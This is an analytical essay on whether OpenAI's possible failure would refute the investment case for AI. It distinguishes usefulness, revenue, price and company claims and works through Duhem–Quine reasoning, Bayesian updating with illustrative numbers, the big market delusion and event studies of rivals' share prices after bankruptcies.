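# Would One AI Company's Failure Refute the Case for Investing in AI?

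## The question and the four claims behind it

OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, is for many people synonymous with generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. It is central to what is, by some measures, one of the largest investment booms in history. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans put infrastructure spending by the four biggest cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, at about $400 billion for 2025, with plans for at least $650 billion in 2026. OpenAI itself spends far more than it earns. Debates about whether all this spending is wise therefore keep returning to the question of whether OpenAI's collapse would show that investing in AI was a mistake.

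### The case that AI could succeed and OpenAI fail

Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, thinks one AI company's failure would not refute the case for investing in AI. Newser's *OpenAI May Be Doomed, but Not the AI Business* (2026) summarizes the argument he made in the New York Times in January 2026. Studies suggest that companies already earn meaningful returns on AI, and Mallaby expects those returns to compound as models improve and users grow more skilled. But most of the billion-plus people who use generative AI each month pay nothing for it and can easily switch to another free product. Mallaby expects this to change once AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) know their users so well that leaving one "might feel like a divorce". AI companies could then earn serious money from subscriptions, advertising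 and shopping.

A company has to survive until then, and Mallaby doubts that OpenAI can. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*, another account of his essay, cites a projection that OpenAI would burn through $8 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2028, with no profit until 2030. OpenAI also planned $1.4 trillion of data centres. Microsoft, Google and Meta can pay for the wait out of older, profitable businesses, which OpenAI lacks. Mallaby bet that OpenAI would run out of money within 18 months, by about July 2027, and that a giant such as Microsoft or Amazon would then absorb it. OpenAI's investors would lose money, chip makers and data-centre builders would have to find new customers, and frightened investors might sell everything connected with AI. Mallaby thinks those sellers would be drawing the wrong lesson, because "an OpenAI failure wouldn't be an indictment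 of AI."

The $1.4 trillion is a weak part of the case. As Evans notes, OpenAI attached no timeline to it, and a company short of cash can shrink its plans, though Mallaby allows for that and still sees a gap. The date he gives for OpenAI running out of money is also uncertain. In a later interview, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, Mallaby spoke of a real chance that this would happen within the next 18 months, the same horizon counted from a later start.

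The argument depends most on the prediction that users will become unlikely to switch. Evans gives some reason to doubt it. Only 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. An agent will not learn much about someone who hardly uses it. If people never form the habit of using chatbots, every company that sells them to the public will miss out on the same revenue, and OpenAI's failure would then count against those companies too.

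Later the same month, the economist Noah Smith (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* Smith had often written that the AI boom might end in a bust, which he regards as a temporary setback because the technology works. Here he instead considered an industry that succeeds wildly while one or more of its flagship companies fail. His examples include Yahoo, which lost its early lead on the internet, BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia, which lost the smartphone race, and Studebaker, which no longer sells cars. Smith picked cases in which the early leader lost, so they cannot show how often that happens, but he only needs to show that it can.

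Smith worried about OpenAI's costs, which rise with every question a user asks, and about its dependence on other firms' chips and data centres. He also worried about commoditisation, in which rival products become interchangeable and competition pushes the price down towards cost. When he wrote, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were reportedly planning to put $60 billion into the company, so a collapse would hurt a lot of investors. He feared that people would then wrongly judge the whole sector by OpenAI, causing a temporary and "unwarranted" chill in American AI investment that would let Chinese companies take the lead.

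When Smith raised these worries with current and former OpenAI employees, they replied that the worries didn't matter, because OpenAI would be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI can mean AI that is better than people at most reasoning tasks, but Smith thinks some insiders mean a superintelligence that makes all commercial competition irrelevant. Smith calls this reasoning Pascal's Wager, after the philosopher's argument that an infinite reward justifies a bet at almost any odds, and says it is not a business model.

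The idea is still current. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the share prospectus of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, as a plan built around AI that improves AI, with an admission that the company will lose to its rivals without it. But if the race does have a single winner, OpenAI's collapse would mean that somebody else wins the prize, which gives little reason to doubt that the prize exists.

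Much of this draws on an older comparison between OpenAI and Netscape, whose browser gave many people their first sight of the web. The technology writer John Gruber made it in December 2024, in a passage reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Netscape listed on the stock market in August 1995, barely sixteen months after its founding, and its shares doubled on the first day, as Liat Ben-Zur recounts in *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape*. Microsoft then used its hold on the personal computer to push its own browser. Gruber argued that investors had been right about the web but wrong to think that Netscape was a good way to bet on it. He called generative AI a real revolution too, but one with "no technical moat", meaning that no technical barrier stops a competitor from building the same thing. He expected it to become a commodity layer that could not support a lasting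 giant.

Evans adds that Microsoft won the browser market, but the victory turned out not to matter because other companies created and kept the value elsewhere on the web. An investor who had picked the winning browser would still have missed that value. The comparison is limited, though, because a browser cost far less to build than a leading AI model. Evans allows that models may become like airliners or advanced chips, with each generation costing more than the last until only a handful of companies can afford to continue. Those companies might or might not be able to keep prices high.

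Ed Zitron takes the opposite view in *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (Where's Your Ed At). He argues that OpenAI is weak because its product is weak: generative AI is very expensive to run and has "no mass-market utility" on the scale of cloud computing or smartphones. Others argue that OpenAI has signed so many contracts and taken so much money from other companies that its failure would bring down the sector, however useful AI may be.

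### Four claims

"Investing in AI was a mistake" can mean several things, and so can its denial. Four claims need separating.

- The *usefulness claim*: AI is, or will be, a valuable technology for its users.
- The *revenue claim*: the AI industry as a whole will earn enough to repay the capital spent on it.
- The *price claim*: AI shares and debt bought at today's prices will earn an adequate return.
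- The *company claim*: one named AI company, OpenAI for instance, will prosper.

The revenue claim and the price claim together make up the *investment case*. The usefulness claim supports that case, since people do not keep paying for a useless product, but does not imply it. Each of the first three claims can be true while the next is false.

A product can be useful without bringing in revenue. Hundreds of millions of people came to rely on web browsers, but Microsoft gave its browser away. Selling browsers became a poor business, and users kept nearly all of the benefit.

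AI companies can earn the revenue they need even if investors paid too high a price for them. Suppose the companies spend $100 billion on data centres and models and eventually earn $150 billion from them after running costs. The industry has more than repaid its capital, but an investor who paid $300 billion for those companies has lost half the money. Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, against an offer price of $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Five days later they closed at $81.91, as Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. Somebody who bought at the opening trade had lost more than a quarter of the stake, while somebody who bought at the offer price had lost about 1%. Five days prove nothing about long-run returns, but these two investors own the same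 business and could hold the same opinion of it, and their results differ because they paid different prices.

Finally, the price claim can be true even if the company claim is false. If an investor puts $100 into each of three model developers, and one goes bankrupt while the other two double in value, the $300 becomes $400. An investor who held only the bankrupt company would lose everything.

The writers above line up differently once the claims are apart:

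| | Usefulness | Revenue | Price | Company (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby | Accepts | Accepts, once users are hard to lose | Calls OpenAI's shares overvalued | Rejects |
| Smith | Accepts | Expects large profits, perhaps after a bust | Leaves open | Doubts |
| Gruber | Accepts | Doubts it for companies that sell models | Rejects: sees a bubble | Rejects |
| Zitron | Rejects | Doubts, because of the costs | Not his main point | Doubts |

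Someone who calls AI a bubble and someone who calls it a revolution may not disagree, since the first is talking about prices and the second about usefulness. Gruber says both things in the same paragraph. Mallaby and Gruber seem to be allies, but they disagree about the revenue claim. Mallaby thinks AI companies will one day be able to keep their customers and charge them, while Gruber thinks competition will prevent it. Zitron disagrees with the others about usefulness, and there the evidence has gone against him. OpenAI's customers paid it $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which would be a lot for a product without a mass market. That revenue does not settle whether the industry will earn back what it has spent.

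Mallaby is very probably right if "AI" in his phrase "an indictment of AI" means the technology, but if it means the investment case, his claim also depends on his prediction about loyal users.

### What counts as failure

In this report, failure means insolvency, where a company cannot pay what it owes, or a forced sale, where the owners sell because the money would otherwise run out. A missed target or a lower valuation is a setback. The difference matters because the two are often confused in headlines.

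OpenAI had a setback in the autumn of 2026, but it has not failed, because it can still raise billions of dollars. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it had expected, and by 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early November it had reportedly secured $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

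A loss-making year is not a failure either. The research group Epoch AI describes how a developer can make money on every model and still lose money every year. For example, a model that cost $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion after running costs has paid for itself. But if the developer spends $5 billion on the next model in the same year that the $2 billion arrives, it loses $3 billion. The developer can continue this way as long as investors cover the losses, but becomes insolvent when they stop.

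Mallaby's scenario is a forced sale, which would affect owners, users, lenders and suppliers very differently. Suppose that Microsoft bought OpenAI for a small fraction of $1.25 trillion. Recent shareholders would lose most of their money. ChatGPT would keep working, and its users might notice only a new name on the bill. Lenders could do well if the buyer took over the debts. Suppliers might gain a richer customer, or lose one if the buyer had spare data centres and cancelled the orders. The company claim would therefore be false for the owners, but the usefulness claim would be unaffected. The sale would also be some evidence for the revenue claim, because a rich buyer that pays a substantial price presumably expects to earn something from the business. A bankruptcy in which nobody wanted the models at any price would be much worse news.

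### The parts of the industry and who pays whom

Four kinds of company make up the AI industry. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, design the processors. Compute providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave buy the processors, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to train large models and run them for customers. Application companies build products on top of the models, such as programs that draft contracts. Some firms do several of these things. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing capacity, trains its Gemini models and uses them in its search engine. Model developers also sell directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

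The money comes from the customer and passes down the chain. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for the contract program. The application company pays $60 of that to a model developer, the developer pays $40 to a compute provider, and the provider spends $25 on chips. The industry's sales add up to $225, but only $100 came from outside, and that $100 has to cover every company's costs and repay all their investors. The revenue claim is about this outside money. A chip maker's record sales cannot establish it, because a developer may be paying for its computing with investors' cash, and some of those investors are its own suppliers. Amazon and Google, which both rent computing to Anthropic, stood to own more than a quarter of it after its listing, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026).

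The chain also shows that one developer can be a small part of the industry. Evans counts about half a dozen organisations with leading models of roughly equal ability, which overtake one another every few weeks. He adds that an application's users don't know or care which model it runs on. If its model developer failed, an application company could switch to another, with some trouble.

As of December 2026, OpenAI is still private and hopes to list in the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, which was more than its revenue. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history.

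Reuters reported in *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) that many investors saw Anthropic as a proxy for AI shares in general and had hoped its listing would revive the industry's momentum. Anthropic closed 17% above its offer price on its first day of trading, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

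## What one failure can prove: refutation and evidence

If OpenAI ran out of money, as Mallaby expects, that would refute the company claim about OpenAI. It would also refute the belief that every AI company will succeed, because a single counterexample disproves a statement about every member of a group. But hardly any investor holds that belief, and people who back young firms expect many of them to fail.

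The revenue claim is much harder to refute because it concerns a total. Suppose ten developers spend $10 billion each. One goes bankrupt and earns nothing, and the other nine each earn $12 billion after running costs. The industry has spent $100 billion and recovered $108 billion, so the revenue claim is true despite the bankruptcy. It would be true even after nine bankruptcies if the tenth company earned enough.

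A failure does make the revenue claim harder to satisfy, because the money the bankrupt company spent still counts. In the example, the nine survivors spent $90 billion but had to recover $100 billion. If instead one giant had spent $40 billion and earned nothing, the others would have to recover $100 billion on $60 billion of spending, or about $1.67 for every dollar. A large company's failure can therefore make the claim harder to satisfy even if it is not evidence about other companies. The effect is smaller after a forced sale, because whatever ChatGPT earned under its new owner would also count.

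People who think that OpenAI's failure would settle the matter seem to have an argument like this in mind:

1. If the investment case holds, OpenAI will succeed.
2. OpenAI has failed.
3. Therefore the investment case does not hold.

The argument is a valid one, of the form logicians call modus tollens, so anyone who accepts the first two statements has to accept the third. But the first statement is doubtful, because customers could pay AI companies more than enough to repay all the capital while OpenAI still went bankrupt. Its managers might order more computing capacity than it could ever use, its investors might lose patience a year before the revenue arrived, or Google or Anthropic might take its customers. To make the first statement believable, its defender has to add conditions that rule all of this out: if the investment case holds, *and* OpenAI's managers are competent, *and* its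 financing lasts, *and* its rivals do not take its customers, then OpenAI will succeed.

This longer statement and OpenAI's failure together imply only that at least one of the four conditions is false. The investment case may or may not be false.

### Which assumption to blame

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics at the start of the twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains his argument that nobody can derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. The physicist also needs a good deal of other theory and assumptions about the instruments and surroundings. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or something else used to derive the prediction is wrong, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point from physics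 to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis.

Two episodes from astronomy show how hard it can be to tell whether a prediction failed because the theory was wrong or because another assumption was. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory either, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan does not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and the orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

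An investor who blames OpenAI's managers for its failure may be right or wrong, like the astronomers who proposed unseen planets to explain unexpected orbits. Astronomers could test their explanations by looking for the planets, and they found Neptune but not Vulcan. The investor should likewise be able to point to evidence of bad management besides the failure itself, such as an order for computing capacity that was reckless given the information available at the time. If bankruptcy alone counts as evidence of bad management, the same excuse works for every bankruptcy, and no number of them could count against the investment case.

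Quine held that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of their other beliefs, and this is logically true. The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objected that people who draw sweeping conclusions from it confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. If forty AI companies went bankrupt, an investor could blame forty sets of managers without contradicting himself, but nobody would have any reason to agree with him. Still, protecting a central belief isn't always stubbornness. Gershman (2019) notes that psychologists commonly treat this sort of resistance as a flaw in human reasoning, though it led to the discovery of Neptune.

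### How much a failure should change the odds

Most people who watched OpenAI collapse would feel that they had learned something about AI investment, and they would probably be right. A failure can be evidence against a claim without refuting it, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the effect. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Then:

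new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The odds convert back to a probability when divided by one plus the odds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that an event supports a claim only if the event is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. An event that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim, however dramatic it is.

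Refutation is the extreme case, in which an event could not happen if the claim were true. The likelihood ratio is then zero, and so is the claim's probability after the event, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* shows. OpenAI's failure would therefore refute the revenue claim only if OpenAI could not possibly fail in an industry that repays its capital. Smith's examples of Yahoo, BlackBerry and Studebaker are enough to reject that view.

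Applying the rule to less extreme cases requires numbers. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose someone gives the revenue claim a probability of 0.6.

Most start-ups fail even in good industries, so suppose a small AI start-up has a 0.85 probability of failing if the revenue claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. If the start-up fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89. The odds that the claim is true fall from 1.5 to 1.34, and its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.57.

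Now suppose the industry's leader fails, an event with a probability of 0.25 if the revenue claim is true and 0.60 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is about 0.42, so the odds that the claim is true fall to 0.625 and the probability falls to 0.38. Somebody who thought the claim more likely true than false now thinks it more likely false.

In the next case, the leader fails because running its models costs more than customers will pay, and its competitors face the same costs and prices. The industry could still recover, for instance if costs fell quickly, so this event might have a probability of 0.05 rather than zero if the claim is true, and 0.40 if it is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.125, which lowers the probability of the claim to 0.16.

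Finally, suppose the leader fails because its executives stole the money. Fraud is about as likely in a good industry as in a bad one, but it may come to light slightly more often when money is short. Let the probability of this failure be 0.030 if the revenue claim is true and 0.032 if it is false. The probability of the revenue claim then falls only from 0.6 to 0.58.

| Event (illustrative numbers) | Probability if the revenue claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Revenue claim afterwards (0.60 before) |
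|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small start-up fails | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Leader fails, cause unknown | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Leader fails because costs exceed prices across the industry | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| Leader fails through fraud | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

If the revenue claim is true, the leader's probability of failure is 0.25, with 0.05 from industry-wide costs and 0.20 from all other causes. If the claim is false, the probability is 0.60, with 0.40 from industry-wide costs and the same 0.20 from other causes. So someone who hears that the leader has failed, and then learns that industry-wide costs were not the reason, should return to 0.6 confidence in the claim. With these numbers, news of the failure is worrying only because the whole industry might share the cause. Other numbers would give a less tidy result, but that possibility would still make finding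 out why a company failed more important than knowing that it did.

The rule also applies to good news. If the leader's failure lowers the probability of the revenue claim, its survival must raise it. Survival has a probability of 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, so it raises the claim's probability from 0.6 to about 0.74. A critic who treats OpenAI's troubles as evidence against the industry must therefore accept its good quarters as evidence in favour. Likewise, Mallaby's allies must accept that if OpenAI's collapse would mean nothing for AI as a whole, its survival means nothing either.

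### Why a leader's failure is stronger evidence

A marginal firm's failure is weak evidence because people expected it anyway. The leader's failure is stronger evidence. If customers will pay enough to repay the industry's capital, some company must receive that money, and the one with the most users is an obvious candidate. Its failure would therefore be much more surprising if the revenue claim is true than if it is false.

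That reasoning holds only if the leader is reasonably typical of the companies that would earn the money, and the writers disagree about whether OpenAI is. Mallaby thinks it is not, because it has no older business to support it. Someone who agrees with him might put the probability of OpenAI's failure at 0.60 if the revenue claim is true and 0.75 if it is false. The probability of the claim would then fall only from 0.6 to about 0.55. Someone who regards OpenAI as the industry's best hope, and its most popular product as the best test of what people will pay, might choose 0.10 and 0.60, and would end up at 0.20. So two people who start with the same confidence in the industry can rationally draw very different conclusions from the same bankruptcy, because they disagree about how likely OpenAI was to fail in a good industry. The share prices of other AI companies on the day would give some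 idea of what investors in general believed about that.

The starting probability matters too. The University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* points out that the rule removes subjectivity from how people should update a probability but not from the probability they start with. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 0.42, an optimist who began at 0.9 would fall to 0.79 and keep investing, while a sceptic who began at 0.3 would fall to 0.15.

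The same goes for different claims. The usefulness claim already has a great deal of evidence behind it, so its starting probability might be 0.97. Suppose the leader's failure has a probability of 0.35 if AI is useful and 0.95 if it is not. By likelihood ratio, the failure is then stronger evidence against the usefulness claim than it was against the revenue claim, but the probability that AI is useful still only falls to 0.92. The same bankruptcy can therefore be fairly serious evidence against the investment case while barely weakening the case for the technology.

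### Sharing the blame

Bayes' rule also helps with Duhem's problem, because it can show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in each of the assumptions behind it. The philosopher Jon Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, applied it to a nineteenth-century puzzle about the Moon, whose motion seemed to be speeding up. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory explained this, but Adams found a mistake in the calculation, and the theory no longer did. Scientists barely doubted Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

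Dorling wanted to know whether that was dogmatic. He supposed that a typical scientist of the time gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about small influences 0.6. After the failed prediction, the rule lowers the theory's probability to 0.897 and the assumption's to 0.003. Dorling found that the theory lost so little mainly because nearly all its serious rivals also failed to predict the Moon's motion. He estimated that only about 2% of a scientist's belief in those rivals went to theories that would have predicted it. The theory's higher starting probability mattered less. If the scientist had started with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the assumption, the theory would still have fallen only to 0.56, and the assumption to 0.067.

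Dorling contrasted this with the case of Karl Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose. Marx's defenders could blame some additional assumption, but plenty of rival theories had implied that living standards would rise, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

AI investors are in a position closer to Marx's than to Newton's. The main rival to the revenue claim is the view that AI costs more to supply than customers will pay, and people who hold that view expect the leader to fail. By Duhem's argument, the failure does not logically refute the revenue claim, but investors cannot protect the claim from this evidence as Newton's defenders protected his theory.

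An example shows how the blame might be divided. Suppose a company is well placed if it has competent managers, lasting funding and a secure customer base. Suppose also that the leader has a 0.75 probability of being well placed, whether or not the revenue claim is true. All the numbers are again illustrative.

| | Chance of failure if the revenue claim is true | Chance of failure if it is false |
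|---|---|---|
| Leader is well placed | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Leader is badly placed | 0.70 | 0.90 |

These figures give the totals of 0.25 and 0.60 in the earlier example (for instance, 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.25). The leader's failure counts against both assumptions. It lowers the probability of the revenue claim from 0.6 to 0.38, as before, and the probability that the leader was well placed from 0.75 to 0.50.

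Investigators can then go through the company's accounts and contracts to find out how well placed it was. If it was badly placed, the probability of the revenue claim rises back to 0.54. If it was well placed and failed anyway, the probability drops to 0.23. The probability doesn't return to 0.6 in this example, because even a badly placed company is slightly more likely to survive in a rich industry.

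Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, argues that this standard Bayesian way of dividing the blame begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and he offers a Bayesian alternative. The practical worry is that the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. A committed optimist could begin with a 0.99 probability that any company that later fails was badly placed. The best protection is to write the probabilities down before the failure, when nobody knows which ones will be convenient.

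### When a second failure adds little

If the leader fails, and then a second developer fails for unrelated reasons with the same probabilities (0.25 if the revenue claim is true and 0.60 if it is false), the likelihood ratio of 0.42 applies twice. The probability of the revenue claim falls from 0.6 to 0.38 after the first failure and to 0.21 after the second. But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two failures are independent, meaning that once we know whether the revenue claim is true, the first failure makes the second neither more nor less likely.

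The two failures will often not be independent. Suppose both developers had borrowed from the same lender, and the lender collapsed. After the first developer fails, people already expect the second to follow, whatever the state of the industry. Suppose the second failure now has a probability of 0.80 if the revenue claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. The second failure then lowers the probability of the claim only from 0.38 to 0.36.

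Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give an everyday example. Two friends predict a thunderstorm tomorrow. If each worked it out separately, the second prediction adds evidence. If both heard the same radio forecast, counting both predictions counts that forecast twice.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann found in experiments that many people treat related signals as independent, so their beliefs swing too far when they hear the same story repeatedly. If OpenAI went bankrupt, thousands of articles would appear, lenders would issue statements, and analysts would cut their price targets. Together, these would amount to one piece of evidence about the revenue claim, plus whatever new facts the articles contained.

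Independence matters still more with large numbers of small failures. The failure of some AI start-up is worthless as evidence, because with hundreds of them in business, at least one is practically certain to fail whether or not the industry is healthy. But the failure rate is evidence. Suppose 95 out of 100 start-ups fail, and the probability of each failure is, as before, 0.85 if the revenue claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. Each survivor is some evidence for the claim and each failure is a little evidence against it. If all hundred results were independent, the claim's probability would fall from 0.6 to below 0.01. That drop is far too large, because start-ups depend on the same investors and many use the same models, so one bad year for fundraising could close dozens of them even in a healthy industry.

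Related evidence usually counts for less, but there are exceptions. Pilditch and colleagues discuss repeated tests with a single measuring device of uncertain reliability. A second positive result from the same device can be worth more than one from a different device, because it makes it less likely that the first was noise. Something similar can happen with companies. Suppose a developer fails because its costs exceed its prices, and most people blame its managers. A year later a second developer, with different managers and lenders, fails in the same way. The second failure is bad news in itself, and it makes the first failure worse news too, because incompetence is now a less likely explanation for it. How much the second failure adds depends on what people already knew. If they had already established that costs exceeded prices across the industry, they would expect a second failure,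 and it would add little.

### From a good industry to a good company

The statement that caused the trouble in the argument against AI also turns up in an argument for buying shares in particular AI companies:

1. If the investment case holds, OpenAI will succeed.
2. The investment case holds.
3. Therefore OpenAI will succeed.

This argument is also valid, but it fails for the same reason. Its first premise depends on all the extra assumptions about managers, financing and rivals. The pessimist and the enthusiast share that premise and draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who rejects it to argue that OpenAI's bankruptcy wouldn't refute the case for AI cannot then use it to recommend OpenAI's shares. Mallaby is consistent, because he accepts that AI will pay off and still expects OpenAI to run out of money.

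In the illustrative example, the start-up's chance of survival is 0.15 if the revenue claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, or 0.11 for someone who gives the claim a probability of 0.6. If that person became certain that the industry would repay its capital, the start-up's chance would rise to 0.15 and the leader's would rise from 0.61 to 0.75. Certainty about the industry would therefore help an investor in one company only a little, and the start-up would still be far more likely to fail than to survive.

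The finance professor Aswath Damodaran calls this mistake the "big market delusion". He describes how investors fall for it in a blog post, *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (2019), and in a paper with Bradford Cornell, *The Big Market Delusion* (2020). It begins with a new market that really will be large. Founders are confident that they will win it, and venture capitalists, who finance young firms, are confident that they can pick the winners. Each company justifies its price by the size of the market and hardly mentions its competitors. A few of the companies succeed, but as a group they are overpriced.

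In August 2015, Damodaran calculated how much revenue each listed online advertising company would need in 2025 to justify its share price. Facebook needed about $129 billion, and all the companies together needed $523 billion. Even on optimistic assumptions, he expected the whole market to reach only $466 billion that year, and his list left out private competitors such as Snapchat. On these figures, any one of the prices might have been reasonable, but they could not all be right. The result depends on his assumptions about market size, profit margins and the cost of capital, and a big enough market would have supported all the prices. Still, the method is good for anyone arguing from a large market to a company's value, because it makes them include the revenue that competitors need to justify their own prices.

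Damodaran named artificial intelligence as a market of this kind in 2019. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, estimated the AI market at $26 trillion in its share prospectus. Damodaran told excessreturnspod, in *Full Transcript*, that he had never seen a larger estimate of a company's potential market. He accepts that the market will be very big even if that figure is too high. But SpaceX has to share it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, and the estimate doesn't help predict each company's share. On the podcast Top Traders Unplugged, he warned that investors could be right about AI as a revolutionary change but "wrong about every investment story we create based on it."

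The winners of earlier booms look easy to pick in hindsight, which makes the inference more tempting than it should be. In *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, on excessreturnspod, Damodaran rejects the idea that they were obvious in 1999 and says selective memory leads people to believe they would have spotted them. Investors in 1999 who expected people to do much of their shopping online were right, but more than two-thirds of the online retailers listed in March 2000 failed, and Amazon lost 90% of its value and came close to shutting down.

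## How share prices react when a rival fails

A company's bankruptcy can be bad or good news for its rivals. Suppose OpenAI went bankrupt because AI models cost more to run than customers will pay. Investors would expect Anthropic to have the same problem and would pay less for its shares. This is the *information effect*: a failure lowers the value of similar companies because it reveals a problem they share. But OpenAI's customers would need another supplier, and those who moved to Anthropic would make it more valuable. This is the *competitive effect*.

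Customers can leave long before a company fails. Chrysler survived in the early 1980s on government-guaranteed loans. When it applied for another $400 million of guarantees in January 1981, its share of new car sales fell by nearly two percentage points because buyers feared a bankruptcy. Lee Iacocca, who ran the company, put the lost sales at $200 million, as Ray (1998) recounts in *Essay I. Intra-Industry Contagion and Competitive Effects Associated With Corporate Liquidation Announcements*. Car buyers worry about repairs, spare parts and resale value. A business that has built its products on OpenAI's models would have similar worries, but someone with a free ChatGPT account would have hardly any.

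A rival's share price reflects the sum of the information effect and the competitive effect. Suppose a rival is worth $100 billion when the leader fails. Investors decide that its existing business is worth $8 billion less than they thought, but that the customers it will gain are worth $5 billion. Its shares fall by 3%. They would also fall by 3% if the loss were $20 billion and the gain $17 billion, so a small movement can hide very bad news about the industry. Only the information effect bears on the revenue claim, because the competitive effect mostly moves money between AI companies. Nobody can read the information effect directly from the price.

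### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for all sorts of reasons. To find out how much of a movement a bankruptcy caused, researchers estimate what the price would have done without it. The method is called an event study, and Jindal and Slotegraaf (2023), in *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy*, carried one out in these steps:

1. They searched news archives for the day on which investors first heard about each bankruptcy.
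2. They took each rival's daily returns from 250 to 50 trading days before the announcement and estimated how its shares normally moved with the stock market. Stopping 50 days early keeps most of the rumours about the coming bankruptcy out of the estimate.
3. They used that relationship to calculate the rival's *expected return* on the announcement day, given what the market did.
4. They subtracted the expected return from the actual return. The difference is the *abnormal return*.
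5. They dropped any rival that had news of its own, such as an earnings report or a new product, within a three-day window around the announcement.
6. They averaged the abnormal returns and tested whether the average differed from zero. The test allowed for the fact that rivals of the same bankrupt company tend to move together. Otherwise, ten airlines falling on one day would count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

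The usual formula for the expected return is a straight line:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and β is its sensitivity to the market. For example, if α is 0.05%, β is 1.5 and the market falls by 2%, the expected return is 0.05% − 3%, or −2.95%. If the share falls by 5%, its abnormal return is the difference, −2.05%.

The researcher also has to choose an announcement window, the days over which to add up abnormal returns. A long window picks up unrelated news, while a short one misses leaks and slow reactions. Jindal and Slotegraaf looked at two days on either side of the announcement and found a clear reaction only on the day itself.

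### What happened to rivals

The best-known study, Lang and Stulz's *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (1992), examined 59 American bankruptcy filings between 1970 and 1989 (Ray counts 58). All were by companies with more than $120 million of liabilities, because Lang and Stulz wanted bankruptcies big enough to matter to a whole industry. On average, the announcements cut the value of competitors by 1%, so the information effect usually outweighed the gain from losing a competitor.

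Reactions varied widely around the average. In industries with above-median debt, competitors lost about 3%, according to Hurulean (2014), in *Intra-Industry Contagion or Competitive effect in Europe*. In concentrated industries (where a few companies make most of the sales) with little debt, they gained 2.2%. Lang and Stulz also found bigger losses where the shares of the bankrupt company and its competitors had tended to rise and fall together.

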